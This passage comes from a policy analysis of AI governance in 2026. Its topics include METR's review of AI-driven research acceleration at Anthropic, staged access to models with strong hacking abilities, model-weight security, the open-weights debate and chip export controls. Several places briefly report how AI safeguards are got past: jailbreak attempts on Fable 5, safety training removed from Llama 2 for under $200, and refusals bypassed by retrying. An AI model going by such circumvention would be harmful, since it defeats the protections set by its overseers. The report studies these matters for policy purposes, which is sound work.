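- In the main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
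- Other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called that judgment very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the boost to their own work at about 12 times, which mostly shows that a person's sense of speed is a poor guide to the pace of a whole company. The public evidence alone makes some acceleration seem likely, but the case for a full doubling rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

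METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose when a redaction mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. That is a serious loss, because a one-time doubling calls for very different policies from a self-reinforcing speed-up.

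Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97.

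The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was some way off, while readers of the private version would have known that the company might be at it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The review doesn't deserve all the credit for that statement, because Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

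In an earlier review, of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from automated research was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal report alone. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models.

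Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and METR has none. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but the November review is decent evidence that METR is still useful, since METR publicly contradicted a company that could have dismissed it.

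Another objection applies even to an auditor with full legal powers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could check. An accountant can compare a balance sheet with bank statements, but an AI auditor often has to decide what the equivalent records should contain.

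### Staff, secrets and models that send nothing back

METR's assessment used about 27 person-weeks on one risk at one company. Anthropic's August report covered four kinds of risk, and the company has published two such reports in 2026. Assessing four risks at each of five developers twice a year, at the depth of METR's assessment, would take roughly 24 full-time auditors. A government could easily afford that, but it would find it much harder to recruit 24 people who understand frontier training and don't expect to work for one of the five companies later.

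Regulators would also need the right to choose what they examine, because an evaluator who depends on the company's permission can't know what it would have found if a request hadn't been refused. The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would not need that permission.

Secrecy from rivals is the hardest limit to judge. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and those developers include Chinese ones. The worry is reasonable, since the American lead is only months. That is a good reason to keep a training method out of a public report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an official with a security clearance. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should see the full assessment and subpoena the company if necessary.

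Every additional reader still adds a risk of leaks. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and probed its systems, but METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk would be lower if inspectors read the files inside the company and no copies left the building.

Incident reports need far less secrecy than research methods. Hospitals benefit from knowing that a model uses old kidney tests, while a competitor gains almost nothing from it. Details of an unrepaired security flaw are an exception, but a regulator can withhold them until a fix is released. A company that cites competition with China as a reason not to report wrong doses probably has another motive.

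Most of this monitoring does not work for open-weight models. A hospital that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers sends no logs to Moonshot, so neither American nor Chinese officials can learn from the developer how the model is being used there. Rules that apply to the user still work. The hospital must report a death to the same regulator whichever country the model came from, and a bank must still explain why it refused a loan. Criminals who download a model will not report what they do with it, so officials are likely to learn of the harm first from victims.

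## Limits on who may use the strongest models

Developers can also limit who gets their strongest models. In a staged release, a small group of defenders, such as the companies that maintain operating systems, gets the model first. Vetted professionals get it next, and then the public gets a version with safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights at all, it does so last, because nobody can reverse that step.

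Companies have mostly set the stages of access themselves. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body set them instead. Anyone could use or download models built for learning, while researchers and businesses would have to register to use stronger ones. Only vetted organizations could use frontier models, and the operator would log their access and could revoke it. A model that acts with little supervision would move up a tier even if its test scores were modest.

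### Project Glasswing

The main test of staged access so far began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

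The partners mostly used the model to search their own code. Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

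Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

An outside check after about five months, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), was less favourable. It counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 2,736, with 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but anyone can check these counts against the ledger. The number of fixes is a better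 measure of the project than the number of findings, although the ledger leaves out much of what partners repaired in their own systems.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to its Project Glasswing cybersecurity program, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

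### The same model for the public

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model. The weaker Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and users are told when this happens.

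Rerouting happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most of those users were probably harmless. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions. Out of a million sessions, they would flag 50,000, of which at most 100 would be malicious. Outright refusal would therefore leave many legitimate users without an answer, while rerouting at least gives them a decent one. Much of the burden fell on biologists, because Fable 5 rerouted most questions in their field.

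Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak, which makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, but the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it keeps records of Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to catch attacks that get through.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. It objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass that prompted the order had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic later restored access to both models with government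 approval.

Nationality is a poor guide to danger, since the order cut off British hospitals but would not have stopped an American criminal. To comply with such an order without cutting off everyone, a company would have to know every user's citizenship. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need citizenship checks.

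### Tiers for security work

In October Anthropic moved its Glasswing members into a three-tier program that other security teams can apply to join. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
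| Red Team | Attacking systems with permission, to test them | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | 25 | None; the US government helps review |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give a registration number, and those that want the Red Team tier must also show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or published research. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

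Identity checks make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, but they do little to stop a vetted employee who turns criminal or a thief who takes over an approved account. Partly for that reason, Anthropic limits access keys to seven days and plans to stop using them for this program.

The same split applies to the November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Vetted security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, and life scientists can apply through a separate program. Scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that restricted capabilities reach ordinary products quickly. Opus 5.5, which the public can use, scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Safeguards now keep much of this capability from the public, even though the public model has it.

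There is little evidence on actual harm. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after Fable 5. This is evidence against predictions of an immediate surge, but it doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of better defenses, and victims may not yet have discovered some attacks.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched a similar program, Daybreak, on May 12. The trade site CyberScoop reported that it had three levels: the standard GPT-5.5 for general work, a version with trusted access for defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized tasks under tighter control. OpenAI reorganized the program in August. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes a Blue tier with adjusted safeguards and a Red tier with specialized models for riskier research, such as writing exploits.

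Daybreak relies on security vendors more than Glasswing did. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a plan to build the models into products that defenders already use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that the partners include 16 major vendors. A small hospital could benefit from these products without employing anyone who would pass a Red Team check, though it would depend on its vendor to use the model well.

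### Theft and copying

Vetting users is pointless if an attacker can steal the weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
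5. those states' highest-priority operations

They judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years and government help. A company at level three could keep the March model from a ransomware gang but not from a determined intelligence agency.

One useful defense against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about six months at a megabit per second. The limit has to leave enough bandwidth for customers' traffic, and it doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

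Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The copy usually falls short of the original, and its makers still need compute and a capable model to start from. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distill Claude to build competing models in authoritarian countries.

Distillation is hard to stop because each request can look like ordinary use. A developer can look for suspicious patterns across many requests, but someone copying the model can spread their requests over many accounts. A model with 200 vetted customers is much easier to protect than one with hundreds of millions of users. Public release therefore helps rivals catch up even when the weights stay secret.

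### How quickly a limit wears out

A limit on access works only until someone else offers the same capability without restrictions, and the capability then keeps getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. An earlier analysis, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimates a slower fall of five- to ten-fold a year.

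In October, an open-weight model built attacks on Firefox that cost roughly $1,000 each. The table applies the fastest and slowest of these rates to that price.

| Time from now | 13-fold fall per year | 5-fold fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 6 months | $277 | $447 |
| 1 year | $77 | $200 |
| 2 years | $6 | $40 |

At the faster rate, a criminal with $10,000 could afford ten such attacks today and about 1,700 in two years. None of Roodman's benchmarks measures hacking, so the rate for hacking could be quite different. But even at the slower rate, a teenager could afford these attacks in two years.

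How soon the cheap version arrives depends on how far open-weight models trail closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the gap at four to seven months, based on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated attacks on whole networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network attacks. A long run cost roughly $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

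AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the jump Mythos Preview made in April. But in October Epoch AI found that open models lagged the frontier by six to seven months, which puts the best open-weight model close to where the frontier stood when Glasswing began. The lag may be longer on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

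In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly estimated that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so Glasswing could provide a head start of only months.

### The dispute over open weights

The June 12 order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer open weights. A bank in Seoul that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a decision in Washington. If it had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no government or company could have switched the model off from abroad.

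Open weights help researchers, including AISI, which uses them for some of its safety research. They also let others compete with a model's maker and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. The effect on competition may be smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). Falling prices matter more to businesses than to criminals, who have a reason to choose an open-weight model even at a higher price, because nobody monitors it.

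Even with free model weights, poorer countries must still pay for chips and electricity. Those costs can also fall quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

China uses this openness in its diplomacy. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." The offer is attractive partly because American companies keep their best models closed. The offer also gives Chinese developers influence over the software that other countries build on.

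The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model therefore reveals little about the altered copies people share. Safeguards also barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts usually got past the refusal.

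After the break-in at Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team then turned to an open Chinese model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies it as GLM-5.2 and quotes a reply from Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk. Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates how much open models help defenders, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

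Delangue's experience is a serious criticism of how the companies ran their safeguards. A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait two days for approval, let alone two weeks, so likely targets need access in advance. His experience is weaker evidence for publishing every model, because vetted access could have solved the same problem. The benefits of openness probably outweigh the risk for most models. The case for delaying publication is much stronger for a model that can break into well-defended systems or help make a pathogen, at least until defenders have had time to use it.

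As with a refused license, though, the delay protects nobody once a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model.

### What to do with the time

Toner calls the interval before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare. For software, preparation chiefly means patching, which has so far been too slow. In May Anthropic estimated that its scans of open-source software had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws. Its dashboard listed 421 fixes after five months, or about 84 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix 3,900 flaws, even if they fixed no others, while the buffer is closer to seven months.

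Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster than volunteers can. Anthropic's business customers used a public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteer projects need people to check reports and write fixes, so paying maintainers may now do more good than further scanning. OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, aims to help with this work. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects have joined, including Python and curl.

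In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support over six months, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026). Much of that is the company's own product, valued at the price it sets, so the sum is a poor guide to how many flaws will get fixed.

A patch also has to reach users. Attackers can turn a published fix into an attack before users install it, so a hospital that installs updates every three months could be worse off once the flaw is known. Faster updates help, as do measures that also protect against undiscovered flaws, such as stronger logins and dividing a network so that one stolen password doesn't open all of it. Banks can call customers back on a known number before large transfers. One Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that involved a hacked email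 account and fake phone calls.

Defenses against biological attacks take longer to build than defenses against cyberattacks. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Governments can test wastewater for new pathogens, stockpile good masks and improve ventilation in crowded buildings. These defenses work whichever model an attacker used and whatever a rival state does, and some also help against natural outbreaks. But a country can't refit its schools or build vaccine factories in seven months, so developers have good reason to keep biological safeguards in place longer than cyber ones. Governments shouldn't wait for evidence of an attack before they start building these defenses.

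### Who gets left out

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies. Choosing them made sense for speed, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects an enormous number of people. But the choice also gave JPMorganChase a defensive tool that smaller banks lacked. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it, even if its own staff are excellent.

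Open applications are fairer than invitations, but the paperwork for the Red Team tier favors established firms, and independent researchers can't apply for that tier. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

The White House reportedly extended government control to the partner lists in July. Such control would replace a company's commercial interests with the interests of a state. The US government could favor allies, or refuse access to a country during a trade dispute. It might also want its intelligence agencies to keep some newly found flaws secret and use them. Published criteria and a right to appeal to an outside body would limit such abuses, whether a company or a government chooses the partners. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

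Chinese hospitals and power companies are unlikely to get Mythos 5.2 under any of these arrangements. But they run much of the same open-source software, so when a Glasswing partner patches Linux, they can install the patch too.

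## Controls on chips and computing power

Every frontier AI developer needs chips, which a government can count, unlike copies of model weights. So few factories make these chips that one government can influence who gets them. Chip controls are therefore one of the few safeguards that can affect foreign developers who have no reason to obey American licensing law.

### A few suppliers

The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make processors that Nvidia and others design. TSMC then packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the dominant firms at each step.

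| Step | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC | Almost all |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | No rival at comparable scale or quality |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | All between them; SK Hynix had more than half of sales in 2025 |

The AI supply chain is narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each sensitive item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

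Only one of the firms in the table is American, but the United States has more influence than that suggests. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need an American license.

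### The controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on October 7, 2022. A year later it issued three more rules that changed the limits on chips, extended the controls on equipment and added companies to a trade blacklist, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

In January 2025, the Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. In April 2025, the Trump administration had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, but it allowed them again that summer.

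The biggest loosening came in January 2026. Until then, the bureau had presumed that it would refuse a license to sell China a chip like Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case. By December 2026, the main rules were these:

| Where the chip is going | Rule |
|---|---|
| To China, if it is no stronger than an H200 | License, decided case by case |
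| To China, if it is stronger | License, which the bureau presumes it will refuse |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | License |
| To a data center anywhere that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies | License, since November 19, 2026 |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company with American headquarters |

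The conditions for an H200 license in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must show that the exports won't cause shortages for American buyers. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that these customers include anyone who would use the chips remotely.

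The rule on subsidiaries dates from 2023, but the end of the Biden framework left some doubt about whether it still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance of May 31, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

That guidance concerned chips a Chinese company buys, but a company can also rent computing power from someone else's data center. For years, American export law mostly did not restrict such rentals. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

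The November rule narrows this exception by regulating the chips in the data center. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement just by not asking.

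The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

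This threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to do the 10^26 operations at which several American frontier AI laws start to apply. The threshold therefore also covers many smaller projects, including the everyday use of existing models. A Chinese carmaker that rented 1,000 H100s for customer service would put the data center over the threshold, just as an AI developer renting the same number would.

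Data centers count together if they are linked to work as a unit, and a change in who uses the chips after a sale can also require a license. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until January 19.

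The same rule formally removed the Biden framework's control on model weights. The government can still use export law against a model in other ways, as it did in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. But the new restrictions apply mainly to the computing power behind a model.

### What Congress is considering

Congress could put the limits on remote access into law, which would make them harder for a later administration to drop or a court to overturn. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act for this purpose, 369 to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by the data-center services company Introl.

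Congress could also tighten chip export controls through the defense bill it passes every year. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 3, 2026) reported that Congress was weighing tighter controls for that year's bill. Lawmakers tried something similar in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but Congress left it out of the 2025 defense bill.

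The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The bill will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States cannot control the whole supply chain alone, and in November 2026 it signed an accord with other governments to protect the chain. Reports differ on whether nine or ten governments signed. *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, lists the United States and eight partners. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the US State Department's statement of November 15 also includes Singapore. The ten are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates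 and the United Kingdom.

The accord, formally the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, treats the security of sensitive technology, and of infrastructure such as ports and power systems, as a shared responsibility. The State Department also proposed five working groups. But the declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. Of these, the Netherlands matters most for chips because ASML is based there.

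The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative whose members include 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, but considers it the best available forum of its kind. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the declaration a blockade of the AI supply chain. That exaggerates what the text does, although closer coordination could make a future blockade easier.

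### Checks that could be added

Export rules depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them. Governments and researchers have proposed four main ways to get this information or to limit what the chips can do.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | A condition of H200 licenses, and part of complying with the November rule | Who rents the chips, and who owns that company | What the customer does with them |
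| Chip registry | A proposal | Who last reported having a chip | Whether the chip is still there |
| Location verification | Optional Nvidia software; no general legal requirement | That a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Who is using it |
| Limits in the hardware | Research designs and prototypes | That a chip needs permission to exceed a limit | Whether the limit resists tampering |

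Customer checks are the most developed of these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The November rule works through chip sales, so it also affects cloud companies abroad. Ownership matters more than a customer's address. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage that requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to look into direct and indirect ownership.

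A registry would track chips instead of customers. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every change of owner, with random audits to check that chips are at their registered locations. Without audits, the registry would mainly record what owners chose to report. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry.

Location verification could make some of those audits unnecessary. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in China. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from a chip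 in China or from a nearby chip with a slow connection.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. An optional tool helps an honest data center prove its chips are where they should be, but it gives no information about customers who don't install it.

The most far-reaching controls would be built into the chips themselves. A chip could stop or slow down after a certain amount of work unless it received a new license signed by a regulator. Another design would let chips exchange data quickly within a small group but slowly between groups. These chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but would be much less useful for training a very large model.

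These designs are hard to trust because whoever issues the licenses can switch off a hospital's chips during a political dispute, and so could a hacker who stole the signing key. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. Chinese buyers would probably prefer a weaker domestic chip to one that Washington could disable, so hardware limits seem much more promising as part of an agreement than as something one side imposes.

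### What the controls have done so far

China seems to have a small share of the world's advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that attribute 1.12 million of 20.2 million such chips to China, or 5.5%. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. If a third of those were also Chinese-owned, China's share would double to about 11%. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which a count by owner does not include in China's share.

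The January rule could change this more than the November one does. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, its volume cap would allow up to 500,000 for China, which would add about 45% to China's known stock. Beijing would also have to let its companies buy the chips, and in 2025 it discouraged purchases of the H20.

Chinese production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. China's factories have had to make chips without EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

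The clearest estimate of a delay comes from Moonshot, which has relied on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. It expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). A company that wants looser rules has reason to stress the damage, but it also has reason to reassure its investors and customers. The estimate is plausible, though it assumes a complete loss of access that hasn't happened.

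Controls cost American companies money as well. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion after the government stopped H20 sales in 2025. The Cairo Review puts the damage to the whole chip industry in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That estimate is much harder to check because it depends on what the companies would otherwise have sold. China also responded with limits on rare earths and other critical minerals, which hurt manufacturers that had nothing to do with AI.

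### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

Any measure of China's stock has to allow for smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, probably about 5,000 chips.

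The largest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips. Johnson relays reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts chip sales to China at more than $7 billion. Neither figure is a confirmed total for smuggled chips.

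Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). Lawmakers plan to continue investigating.

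If the estimates are right, smuggling weakens the controls considerably but does not make them pointless. The median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 is equal to about an eighth of China's known stock.

### Whether the controls make AI safer

Supporters of chip controls argue that a rival with fewer chips advances more slowly, which gives the leader time to be careful. Their best evidence comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Moonshot's estimate also supports their argument.

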